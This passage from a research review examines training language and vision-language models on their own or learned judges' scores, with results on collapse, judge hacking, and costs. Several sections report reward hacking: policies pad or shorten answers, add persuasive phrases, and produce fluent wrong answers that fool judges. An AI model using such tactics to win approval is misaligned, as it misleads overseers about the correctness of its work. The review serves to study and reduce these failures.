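| Majority vote | Slow loss of accuracy |
| Certainty, measured by the distance from a uniform distribution | Slow loss of accuracy |
| Product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Low entropy, averaged over the tokens | Repetitive padding |
| Average log probability of the tokens | Repetitive padding |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for a ten-token answer and 0.00003 for a 100-token answer, so shorter answers get higher rewards. Averaging the log probabilities removes this advantage but rewards repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Adding 80 repeated tokens at −0.01 each to a 20-token answer with an average log probability of −0.5 raises the average to about −0.11.

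GvU and SUDER avoid both exploits. They score a generated picture by how likely the prompt is given that picture, and the prompt is fixed, so the policy can't shorten or pad it.

How soon training fails also depends on the starting model. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while the rewards for a Qwen model already trained on reasoning examples stayed more than 80% accurate throughout. He et al. propose using the time to failure to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with known answers. Across seven models, this predicted the gains well and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than measuring them directly. They define failure as the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Measuring that accuracy requires known answers, although they say the method needs none.

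### Why more problems can make it worse

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384, with 600 steps in each run. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more it collapsed, meaning that the reward rose while accuracy fell. These results held in all three repeat runs with 32 problems and all three with 512. Reusing problems can't be the cause of the collapse, because each step used 32 problems, so a run went through the smallest set 600 times and the largest only about once.

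Even training on 32 problems whose majority answers were mostly wrong didn't cause a collapse. Accuracy rose on two separate benchmarks, although the model became certain of wrong answers to the training problems. He et al. suggest that a small training set changes the model only locally. In support of this, the KL divergence from the starting model reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

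Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a different explanation, in which problems influence one another through shared parameters. In the simplest version, every problem has two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". The log odds of "yes" for problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ belongs to one problem, v is a leaning towards "yes" that all the problems share, and λ is the strength of the sharing. If p is the probability of "yes" and the vote is among three outputs, training on one problem alone changes its log odds at a rate proportional to

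F = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

This is Yang and colleagues' equation for majority voting, rewritten for log odds instead of probabilities.

If half the problems lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", their effects on v cancel at first. Random sampling then shifts v slightly, perhaps towards "yes". As long as the majority answers have probabilities below about 79%, this shift strengthens the effect of the "yes" problems and weakens that of the "no" problems, so the effects no longer cancel and v moves further in the same direction.

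The instability ends once the individual problems have become confident. With N problems, each receives only 1/N of the training signal, so this takes longer in a larger set. The shared leaning collects the signal from all the problems and grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. Above a critical number of problems, it has time to flip the "no" problems:

critical N ≈ ln(1/δ) ÷ [λ² × ln(F* ÷ F₀)]

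Here δ is the size of the first random shift, F₀ is the value of F for the majority answer at the start, and F* is the maximum of F, about 0.096. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when N × λ² × ln(F* ÷ F₀) reached about 2.6. The table below uses that threshold and an invented λ of 0.1.

| Initial probability of the majority answer | F₀ | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.048 | about 370 |
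| 70% | 0.084 | about 1,900 |
| 75% | 0.094 | about 10,000 |
| 80% | Past the maximum | No collapse |

Halving λ would make these numbers four times as large, so they illustrate the effect of confidence but don't predict the limit for a real model.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Removing the shared leaning from its output layer prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in a real network. The theory ranked the runs by risk, but its yes-or-no predictions were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. A bonus for spreading the answers evenly across each batch suppressed the simplest shared leaning, but another replaced it and accuracy still fell.

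It is unclear whether this happened in He and colleagues' larger runs. In the collapse Ding describes, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem, but a rising reward with falling accuracy could also come from many different wrong answers. If the theory carries over to vision-language models, multiple-choice questions may be especially risky, because a bias towards one option, such as B, would affect every question.

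### Asking for a verdict and adding known answers

A model that rates its own answers can also fail late in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of text-only school mathematics problems. After each solution, the current policy was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability of "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with known answers. They ran each method six times.

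Rentschler and Roberts then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times, and included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts added three frozen models from other developers as judges and averaged their log probabilities of "Yes" with the policy's. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found phrases that most of the judges accepted.

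Training worked much better when the judge's instructions included the correct answer for a small share of the problems. The policy's prompt stayed the same. Accuracy remained stable when the judge had answers to 10% of the problems, and declined slightly but didn't collapse when it had answers to 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples keep the judge's standard of correctness from drifting.

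The form of the reward may be another reason why so few answers were enough. Suppose that, when the judge doesn't have the correct answer, a persuasive phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, which increases the reward by 0.095. When the judge has the correct answer, "Yes" might have a probability of 0.99 for a right solution and 0.001 for a wrong one, a difference in reward of 6.9. With the correct answer available in 1% of cases, the weighted differences are 0.069 for being right (1% of 6.9) and 0.094 for being persuasive (99% of 0.095), so the two pressures are similar in size.

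This calculation uses invented probabilities, but it suggests that the 1% result may not carry over to other training recipes. Rentschler and Roberts subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by its standard deviation, so larger differences in reward have more influence. Standard GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which would remove most of the known answers' extra weight.

Self-assessment can also hold up for longer when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the combination takes search, but checking that 3 × 8 + 1 makes 25 takes one calculation. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B trained with rewards from its own checks improved from just above 60% to over 80%. The untuned version succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt. In the untuned models' runs,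 the accuracy of the rewards fell around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%.

### Errors that also fool other judges

These failures may come from self-grading in particular or from learned judges in general. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on GSM8K with the language model Qwen3-4B, again without images. The model wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the correct one. It then learned, through DPO on pairs of answers, to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou told the model to answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors to exploit.

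Over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. The gap therefore widened because of the judge's verdicts, not the training algorithm.

Zhou then gave the answers to other judges that had not been used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one run.

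| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, so the policy had learned more than a private signal to itself. But the increase was largest for its own judge, at about 25 points, compared with 20 for the larger Qwen model, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. Part of the exploit therefore seems specific to the judge used in training, or to its family. The comparison is rough because Gemma already accepted so many wrong answers before training that it had less room for an increase.

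Using all three judges as the reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

A judge that accepts every answer overstates accuracy by the share of wrong answers, so the largest possible gap between acceptance and accuracy depends on the policy. At 20% accuracy the gap can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason normally, its accuracy was 84% before training, and the gap after training was only 9 points. A strong policy on an easy dataset may therefore appear safe with a judge that would fail badly on harder questions.

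The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. It accepted 1.2% of them this way, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout, compared with 72% when it was told to recalculate the answer before judging. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only an exact match. Used as the training reward, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs.

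This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problems. With reasoning, Zhou's judge solved 93% of them, far more than the policy could without reasoning, so it could have supplied the answers directly. On programming tasks, writing a solution first worsened the judgements of a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters. A vision-language model that misreads a diagram will probably commit to the same misreading when it acts as the judge. A generated picture has no single correct answer for the judge to commit to.

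Zhou's policies learned from verdicts on their own answers, but a policy can also exploit a separate, frozen judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) demonstrated this by using GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 policies on text-only GSM8K problems against eight judges, in 12 combinations. The judges could not see the correct answers, and training used no KL penalty. The table shows six of the combinations, all with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which started at 33% accuracy.

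| Judge | Judge's AUC at the start | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |

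AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The fooled fraction measures how much of the judge's remaining resistance to wrong answers the policy has overcome:

fooled fraction = (wrong answers accepted now − at the start) ÷ (1 − wrong answers accepted at the start)

Qwen2.5-7B, for example, accepted 16% of wrong answers at the start and 47% late in training. Dividing that increase (0.31) by the share it rejected at the start (0.84) gives a fooled fraction of about 0.37.

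Better judges limited the damage, but none of the 12 combinations raised accuracy by more than four points. For the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the judges were the problem, because the same training with known answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with known answers.

Wang also asked whether hacking depends on the judge's quality or on its lead over the policy. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B one, yet it was fooled about 3.5 times sooner. This counts against the lead as the explanation, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the two. Judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less deeply (correlation −0.69), although judges of similar size from different developers varied widely.

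The wrong answers that scored well were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge scored this solution 0.82 out of 1.

A pilot verifier for the vision-language model GLM-4.5V failed more crudely, accepting "a correct number between 0 and 10" as an answer. The phrase fits any right answer in that range without naming one. A lenient judge could also accept a hedged answer such as "four or possibly five", though exact match would reject both.

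### A unified model that grades its own pictures

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) places image generation among the tasks where accurate feedback is hardest to obtain. Majority voting doesn't work for images, so a unified model has to judge each one separately.

In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied how training on such judgements affects Scale-RAE, a unified model with about 3.9 billion parameters. Scale-RAE first produces a latent, a compressed numerical form of the picture. Its language model can read the latent without turning it into pixels and judge whether it matches the prompt. The reward is the score the language model gives to the word "Yes".

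They ran this training with a live grader, which shared the policy's current weights, and with a frozen one. The same parts of the generator were trainable in both setups, so only the grader differed.

As a control, they repeated both versions with a confidence reward, which adds noise to the latent and measures how accurately the model removes it. They ran each of the four combinations five times with GRPO. The table shows the changes in GenEval and DPG-Bench scores, in percentage points.

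| Reward | Grader | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Variety within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the match with the prompt | Frozen | −7.6 | −3.0 | 0.91 |
| Verdict on the match with the prompt | Shared | −9.4 | −3.9 | 0.85 |
| Confidence in removing noise | Frozen | −0.3 | Not given | 0.60 |
| Confidence in removing noise | Shared | −0.2 | Not given | 0.56 |

With the verdict reward, the model's own score rose in every run, while the average of HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward fell. Chen and Pan call this combination "self-verifier capture". The pictures matched their prompts less well but remained varied and looked normal, which distinguishes capture from collapse. In one example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and in another a white truck became a van. The confidence reward had nearly the opposite effect, making the pictures less varied but hardly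 changing the GenEval score.

These measurements all come from learned scorers. GenEval's detector is a reasonable check here because Scale-RAE started at 49.5%, and Kamath and colleagues found that GenEval agreed well with human judgments of older generators with similar scores. The falls on DPG-Bench and in the preference scores are consistent with the GenEval result.

Comparing the two graders helps separate the effects of self-grading from those of any learned judge. The policy could only exploit existing errors in the frozen grader, and this accounted for 7.6 of the 9.4 points lost with the shared grader. The remaining 1.8 points come from letting the grader change.

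Chen and Pan confirmed that the shared grader got worse. Before training, they prepared pairs of good and bad latents for the same prompts, then had the grader rescore them at intervals. The frozen grader's AUC stayed at 0.812, while the shared grader's fell to 0.630. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the shared grader lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

However, the frozen grader isn't fully independent, since it started as a copy of the policy and may have shared its weaknesses. When Chen and Pan used a separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge every picture, Scale-RAE's GenEval score rose from 49.5% to 56.0%. The gain could be due to the judge's independence or to its greater ability. Testing a frozen judge from an unrelated model with the same initial accuracy as Scale-RAE's own would help distinguish between these explanations.

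With the grader frozen, the rank correlation between its scores and those of the three preference models fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy moved away from its starting point. Chen and Pan tried updating the grader every 2,000 steps with its own labels for the latest pictures. The correlation recovered briefly after each update, but its peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth.

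These losses contrast with the gains reported for GvU (Pan and colleagues) and SUDER (Hong, Zhang and colleagues). Neither method uses a verdict from the model, but the experiments also used different models and training lengths, so it isn't clear which difference matters. The contrast does show that early gains from a self-generated reward don't guarantee that longer training is safe.

Chen and Pan's remedy resembles using a few known answers in text. The grader follows the policy for 250 steps and then stays fixed. From then on, the three preference models' average score replaces the grader's score for one picture in 16. The table shows GenEval scores for Scale-RAE and for Show-o2, a 1.5-billion-parameter unified model with a different design.

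| Reward | Scale-RAE | Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.5% | 73.0% |
| Own grader, fixed after 250 steps | 44.9% | 69.4% |
| The same, with outside scores for 1 in 16 pictures | 54.4% | 75.5% |
| Full method, also with outside scores for about 1 in 16 | 60.2% | 79.2% |
| Outside scores for every picture | 51.5% | 74.3% |

The full method also has the grader judge each latent at several noise levels and concentrates the outside scores on pictures where the current and fixed versions of the grader disagree most.

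Adding a few outside scores from preference models turned the loss into a gain on both models. But unlike the known answers on GSM8K, these scores are themselves proxies. Using them for every picture raised Scale-RAE's average preference score by 1.39, compared with 0.12 when they were used for one in 16, but GenEval improved less. The policy apparently learned to raise its preference scores at the expense of following the prompt.

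## Which signal trains the better model, and at what cost?

Few experiments compare training the same model on an external score and on its own score, and their results conflict. Self-scoring did clearly worse on questions about images and slightly better on image generation. In another experiment, a model judged its own use of an image-cropping tool, and replacing it with a judge more than 30 times its size made almost no difference to accuracy.

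### Questions about images

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with their five-term tool reward, then replaced that reward with a score the model wrote itself. In their example prompt, they ask the model to rate the quality of its previous reasoning from 0 to 1. The table shows accuracy on MMMU, which has university-level questions with images, on HallusionBench, and on V\*Bench, which has questions about small details in large photographs.

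| Reward | MMMU | HallusionBench | V\*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 48.3 | 78.5 |
| The policy's own score | 55.2 | 46.1 | 77.8 |
| Tools | 67.6 | 59.4 | 80.6 |

The paper gives the self-scoring gain on MMMU as 4.9%, but this is the difference in percentage points. The relative gain is 9.7%.

The HallusionBench baseline appears to be wrong. In the paper's main results, 48.3 is the score of the three-billion-parameter model, and the seven-billion-parameter model scores 56.0. Measured against 56.0, self-scoring lowered the score by 9.9 points instead of 2.2, and the tools raised it by 3.4 instead of 11.1. The 13.3-point gap between the two trained models is unchanged and is the strongest evidence in the table. V\*Bench has only 191 questions, so the 0.7-point drop there is about one question and the gain from the tools is about four.

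The tool reward raised Qwen's MMMU score by 17.3 points, but it added only 4.5 points on InternVL2-8B and 4.4 on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, about as much as self-scoring added on Qwen. This comparison is uncertain because the scores listed for the untrained InternVL2-8B match those of a newer model, InternVL3-8B, in the main results. Zhang and colleagues also used the tool reward only to pick the best of four answers from the original Qwen model, then fine-tuned Qwen on those answers. That version scored 56.4 on MMMU, hardly more than the self-scored version.

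Several other differences could have favoured the tools. The tool reward combines five terms, whereas the self-score is one number from one prompt. Zhang and colleagues report no results for other wordings of that prompt and no repeated runs. With four answers per question, a policy that rates most of its answers 0.9 would often give all four the same score, leaving GRPO no difference to learn from.

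The paper's training curves also include a length reward, and its settings list a target length of 1,536, although the five-term formula has no such term. If only the tool run rewarded length, longer reasoning could explain part of the gain on MMMU. The method section says the trained model generates several candidate answers and ranks them with the tool reward, but the supplement says the tools add no delay after training. If the tools helped choose the benchmark answers, some of their advantage came from that selection rather than from training.

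Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower score on HallusionBench to "self-delusion". If the policy describes a cat that isn't in the image, the same weights then check the answer and mark it correct, which reinforces the error. A detector that finds no cat would prevent this.

The ablation is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. That would require measuring how often the policy approved answers that mentioned absent objects, and whether that share grew during training. The paper reports neither. Its table caption attributes the result to mode collapse instead, but gives no measure of variety. The experiment also lacks a run in which a separate vision-language model answers the same rating prompt. If that run also lowered the HallusionBench score, the vague question would be a more likely cause than self-judgement.

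The pattern of gains doesn't fit the explanation well either. The tools' lead over self-scoring was almost as large on MMMU (12.4 points) as on HallusionBench, yet many MMMU questions concern formulas, charts or technical diagrams, where a detector of everyday objects helps little. The penalty for mentioning a cat that isn't in the picture is also weaker than the explanation implies. The visual term compares each mention with its best match among all detected regions, so a dog in the picture would still earn the word "cat" some credit.

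The experiment is fair evidence that one vague self-rating is a poor substitute for a carefully designed reward, but much weaker evidence against self-evaluation in general.

### Image generation

Hong, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order with SUDER, which rewards a picture for making its prompt easy to recover. They trained Janus-Pro-7B on 5,600 prompts from the T2I-CompBench training set, using either SUDER or CLIP similarity to choose the best and worst pictures. The CLIP run trained only generation, so its closest comparison is the SUDER run that also trained only generation.

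| Training | Colour | Shape | Texture | HallusionBench | LLaVABench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.643 | 0.349 | 0.485 | 37.0 | 74.0 |
| CLIP, generation only | 0.770 | 0.561 | 0.732 | 36.9 | 74.0 |
| SUDER, generation only | 0.782 | 0.579 | 0.727 | 37.3 | 77.3 |
| SUDER, both tasks | 0.777 | 0.576 | 0.729 | 38.9 | 81.5 |

The average score across the six T2I-CompBench categories rose by 10.9 points with CLIP, 93% of the 11.7-point gain in SUDER's headline scores, which mix results from two runs. SUDER's biggest lead was on spatial relations, where it scored 0.252 to CLIP's 0.230, which fits CLIP's known weakness with position. CLIP was slightly ahead on texture, and two other categories were practically tied. Without repeated runs, differences this small can't establish which reward is better.

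Hong, Zhang and colleagues also conclude that SUDER is much better than CLIP for understanding, because the LLaVABench score rose to 81.5 with SUDER and stayed at 74.0 with CLIP. But the SUDER run trained the model to describe images as well as generate them, while the CLIP run trained only generation. When both runs train only generation, the gap shrinks from 7.5 points to 3.3, on a benchmark with 60 questions. The CLIP run changed the other understanding scores by at most 0.2 points. CLIP can also score descriptions of an image, so the researchers could have used it to train both tasks.

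SUDER and CLIP use different scoring rules, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the scoring model. *Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the rule the same and changed the scoring model. Its reward has the same form as SUDER's reward for generation. It trained BAGEL with probabilities from either BAGEL's own understanding component or frozen external vision-language models with 4 to 235 billion parameters.

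Training BAGEL with its own probabilities as the reward raised its GenEval score by 5.5 points, compared with 4.3 points using Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the best external scorer. Both rewards added about 10 points on TIIF-Bench, which tests how well generators follow instructions. BAGEL's own reward also led by 2.1 points on GenEval 2 and by 2 on WISE. Larger scorers didn't reliably give better results, and the 235-billion-parameter model was not the best.

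The lead on GenEval is only about seven of its 553 prompts, and GenEval's detector misjudges many of BAGEL's correct pictures. The agreement among three benchmarks with different scoring methods is more convincing. Using the best of several external models also favored external scoring, which still didn't win. This is the best evidence so far that a unified model can train its image generation as well with its own score as with a larger model's.

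Huang and colleagues suggest that BAGEL is a good scorer because its understanding and generation parts share a tokeniser, a vision encoder and training data. The benchmark results alone don't establish this. Researchers could test it by having people rank pictures from BAGEL and from other generators, then comparing BAGEL's and Qwen's rankings with theirs. If the explanation is right, BAGEL should agree with people more than Qwen does on BAGEL's own pictures, and this advantage should shrink or disappear on the others.

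### Replacing a self-judge with a larger model

In the experiment on tool use by Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, a vision-language model writes code to crop or enlarge part of an image. The same model then receives a second prompt and judges whether the new image shows what the question asks about. Its verdict goes into the context for the rest of the reasoning, and the program discards images that the judge calls unhelpful. The total reward is

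r = accuracy + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × consistency + 0.2 × tool use

The accuracy score is 1 if the answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The format and consistency scores are each 0 or −1. The tool-use score is the share of calls that ran successfully and produced a helpful image.

Wang, Xing and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and replaced its self-judgement with judgements from Qwen3-VL-235B. They also tested a version without the helpfulness term in the reward. The last three columns show tool faithfulness. Of the questions that the model answered correctly and produced new images for, this is the share with at least one helpful image.

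| Version | Perception accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | V\*Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No helpfulness term in the reward | 78.1 | 50.2 | 75.5 | 40.8 | 9.8 |
| Self-judge | 79.4 | 51.3 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 53.1 |
| 235B judge | 79.7 | 51.2 | 88.3 | 78.6 | 56.2 |

Replacing the self-judge changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points and raised faithfulness by 1.6 to 3.1 points. On HR-Bench 8K, which has the largest images, adding the self-judge's verdicts to the reward had already raised faithfulness by 43.3 points.

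The reward formula helps explain why faithfulness changes so much more than accuracy. If half of a group's answers are wrong, the accuracy term mostly determines the advantages. But if all 12 answers are right, six with a helpful crop and six with a useless one, the rewards are 1.2 and 1.0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. The judge's score then determines the whole update despite its weight of 0.2, but the update can only change how the model crops, since every answer is already correct.

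The gain in faithfulness from the larger judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, may be an overestimate because the same model also measured faithfulness, though with a different prompt. The two judges also weren't independent, since the smaller model had learned before reinforcement learning from example judgements whose explanations Qwen3-VL-235B had written. The accuracy scores are averages over ten evaluation runs, but the paper reports no repeated training runs.

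The known answers probably also limited the harm from the self-judge. When Wang, Xing and colleagues raised the weight of the tool term above 0.2, accuracy fell, especially on reasoning. They attribute this to the policy favoring tool calls that the judge approves over correct answers.

### Why the results differ

The self-scores measured different things. Zhang and colleagues asked for a general rating of reasoning, while the self-judge in *FaithEyes* judged whether a specific object was visible. SUDER and *Read It Back* used the probability of a fixed prompt instead of a verdict. Huang and colleagues checked this kind of score on pairs of pictures with one deliberate error. When the prompt specified two cats and the picture showed five, the score dropped mainly because the probability of "Two" fell. When a chair replaced a guitar, the probability of "guitar" fell sharply. They used only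 four pairs for each kind of error, but the result suggests the score can respond to a specific mistake.

Self-checking helps more when a model judges pictures it generated than when it re-examines a photograph it has already interpreted to answer a question. The cropping task falls between the two because the judge sees an enlarged detail that was hard to make out in the original image.

The scorer's quality affects self-evaluation too. *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (2025) trains understanding and generation together by having the model reconstruct images from descriptions. Generation scores rose by 4–5%, but understanding improved only modestly. The paper attributes the modest gain to the generator's imperfect reconstructions, which can lead to a good description getting a low score.

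CLIP was also a fairly weak baseline for SUDER. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with Janus-Pro on the same benchmark, a human preference model did better than SUDER on colour (0.81 compared with 0.78), and an object detector did better on spatial relations (0.30 compared with 0.25). Unlike SUDER, their method also had the model write out its reasoning before drawing. T2I-CompBench uses a detector to score spatial relations, which may favour the detector reward. Even so, the comparison suggests that a tool suited to the task could beat SUDER.

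Training length could explain some of the conflict, but not all of it. SUDER's generation training took about 220 updates (five passes through 5,600 prompts with a batch size of 128), and Huang and colleagues trained for 380 steps. Chen and Pan saw self-verdicts lower the GenEval score over runs of thousands of steps, so short runs might miss a later decline. But when Pan and colleagues trained for about 12,000 steps with GvU, which also uses the probability of the prompt, scores on all three generation benchmarks rose steadily. These step counts are only roughly comparable because the amount of data per step differs between experiments.

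Training with tool rewards can also go wrong late in a run. In Zhang and colleagues' run, accuracy on most of the tasks they tracked levelled off after about 1,000 steps, and text reading declined slightly. Their procedure stops training when the reward levels off, so it wouldn't stop a run in which the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, as Rentschler and Roberts observed with self-verdicts.

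### The cost of 512 scores

Huang and colleagues used 32 prompts per training step and 16 pictures per prompt, so each step needed 512 scores. The following estimate shows how much computation different scorers would need for such a step. It uses one measured value, the average of about 1,500 tokens that Wang, Xing and colleagues report for one self-judgement, including the image. The other values are assumptions:

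- A model performs two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token.
- A GPU completes 100 trillion useful operations per second.
- A detector and an image-text encoder together need one trillion operations per picture.
- Each parameter takes two bytes of memory.

Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. Qwen3-VL-235B has 235 billion parameters but activates 22 billion for each token.

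| Scorer | Operations per score | GPU-seconds for 512 scores | Extra memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and encoder | 1 trillion | 5 | A few GB |
| The policy itself, 7B | 21 trillion | 108 | None |
| Frozen copy of the policy, 7B | 21 trillion | 108 | 14 GB |
| External judge, 30B with 3B active | 9 trillion | 46 | 60 GB |
| External judge, 235B with 22B active | 66 trillion | 338 | 470 GB |
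| External judge, 72B, all active | 216 trillion | 1,106 | 144 GB |

Using the policy as its own scorer takes about 20 times as much computation as using the tools. When the work is spread over the 32 GPUs in Huang and colleagues' experiment, scoring takes 0.2 seconds per step with the tools and 3.4 seconds with the policy. Over 380 steps, scoring uses about half a GPU-hour with the tools, 11 GPU-hours with the policy and 36 with the 235B judge.

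Scoring the pictures takes little compute compared with drawing them. Each picture takes 16 denoising steps in this set-up. If every step needs two passes through seven billion active parameters and processes about 1,000 image tokens, drawing one picture takes about 450 trillion operations. Self-scoring then adds 5% to that compute, the 235B judge adds 15%, and the tools add about 0.2%. For an image generator, differences in reward quality are therefore likely to matter more than differences in scoring time.

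For a vision-language model, scoring an answer can take more compute than writing it. Once the model has processed the image and question, writing a 500-token answer takes about 7 trillion operations, a third of the number needed to judge it. The difference in time is smaller because GPUs are less efficient when a model writes tokens one at a time than when it reads many at once.

The type of score also affects how much compute is needed. SUDER and GvU need a single pass, in which a prompt of a few dozen tokens adds little to the compute needed for the image. *AlphaGRPO* (2026) splits the prompt into separate questions and needs an answer to each. With ten questions, a 7B judge would need up to 1,080 GPU-seconds for the 512 pictures, although it could save some of this by processing each picture once and reusing the result. The external version of Huang and colleagues' reward needs only one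 pass per picture, yet it beat *AlphaGRPO* by 6.3 points on TIIF-Bench and 3.3 on GenEval.

Zhang and colleagues give measured times for tool rewards, but none for their self-scoring run. On eight H800 GPUs, a training step with the tools took 5.2 seconds and used a peak of 56 GB of memory per GPU. Ordinary supervised training took 2.5 seconds and 42 GB, and proximal policy optimization took 8.4 seconds and 78 GB.

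The 5.2 seconds include writing the answers and updating the model, so scoring takes only part of that time. The paper gives the batch size as 128 in one place and 4 in another. If the batch size counts answers, a set of 512 answers would take 21 seconds with batches of 128 and 11 minutes with batches of 4. The measurements show that tools needn't take up most of a training step, but they don't provide a reliable time per score.

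### Delays and costs after training

A scorer that rates finished pictures can run on separate GPUs while the generator starts on the next batch. The judge in *FaithEyes* causes more delay because the model must wait for a verdict on each new image before continuing to reason. Wang, Xing and colleagues allow up to five tool calls per answer, but the model learned to make about one.

The *FaithEyes* model also continues to judge its crops after training, yet it uses fewer tokens than its competitors. On HR-Bench 4K, it used 12,580 tokens per question, including those for judging, while CodeV, a similar system trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge, used 22,505. *FaithEyes* made 0.9 tool calls per question and CodeV made 3.2. A crop from a large image can take up many tokens, so discarding useless crops saves more tokens than the judging uses.

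Training *FaithEyes* took 247 GPU-hours for supervised learning and 1,361 for reinforcement learning. Although the system has a self-judge, its training also uses an external 72-billion-parameter model. This model compares answers with the known ones when the fixed rules can't match them, and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer.

### Labels, engineering and coverage

Self-evaluation needs few labels when it uses the prompt as the target. Hong, Zhang and colleagues trained both directions of SUDER with 5,600 prompts and about as many images, which didn't need matching captions. Tool rewards can also do without known answers, but someone had to label the data that trained the detector. If no suitable detector exists, as may happen with faults in a particular machine part, the developer has to collect those labels. *FaithEyes* needed a known answer for every question in reinforcement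 learning, as well as 457,000 examples to teach the model to write code, judge the results and use the verdicts.

The tool reward takes more work to build. Each component of Zhang and colleagues' reward needs its own settings and can fail in its own way. A probability reward uses a model that is already in memory, but self-evaluation can also require extra components, such as the segmentation model that Jin and colleagues use with BAGEL. Pan and colleagues note that little open-source software exists for reinforcement learning on unified models, so even a method with a simple formula can take considerable programming.

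Tools cover fewer tasks than self-evaluation because each measures only what it was built to recognise. A probability reward works with any prompt the model can understand, but it mainly measures whether the picture shows what the prompt mentions. If the prompt mentions a tennis racket, a picture of a bent one may make the prompt's words as likely as a picture of a straight one. A verdict can cover this kind of fault if the model is asked about it and can detect the bend.

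## How can tools and model judgement be combined and checked?

A reward can use both tools and model judgement, and the main design choice is which decisions to give to a fixed rule and which to a model.

### Averaging several scorers

The simplest way to combine tools and model judgement is to average their scores. In T2I-R1, Jiang and colleagues score each picture with several models, including a human preference model and an object detector, and use the mean as the reward.

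Averaging helps when the scorers make different mistakes. If four scorers are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is half that of a single scorer. Averaging also reduces the reward from exploits that work on only one scorer. If stronger colours add 0.2 to the preference score and nothing to the other three, the average rises by only 0.05.

Averaging scores from several scorers can't reveal a flaw that all of them miss. For example, HPS scored the deformed picture of a bird above scissors slightly higher than the clean one. If a detector finds both objects in both pictures, it scores the pictures equally, so its average with HPS still favours the deformed one. Adding a scorer that responds to deformities, such as ArtifactReward, would reverse the order.

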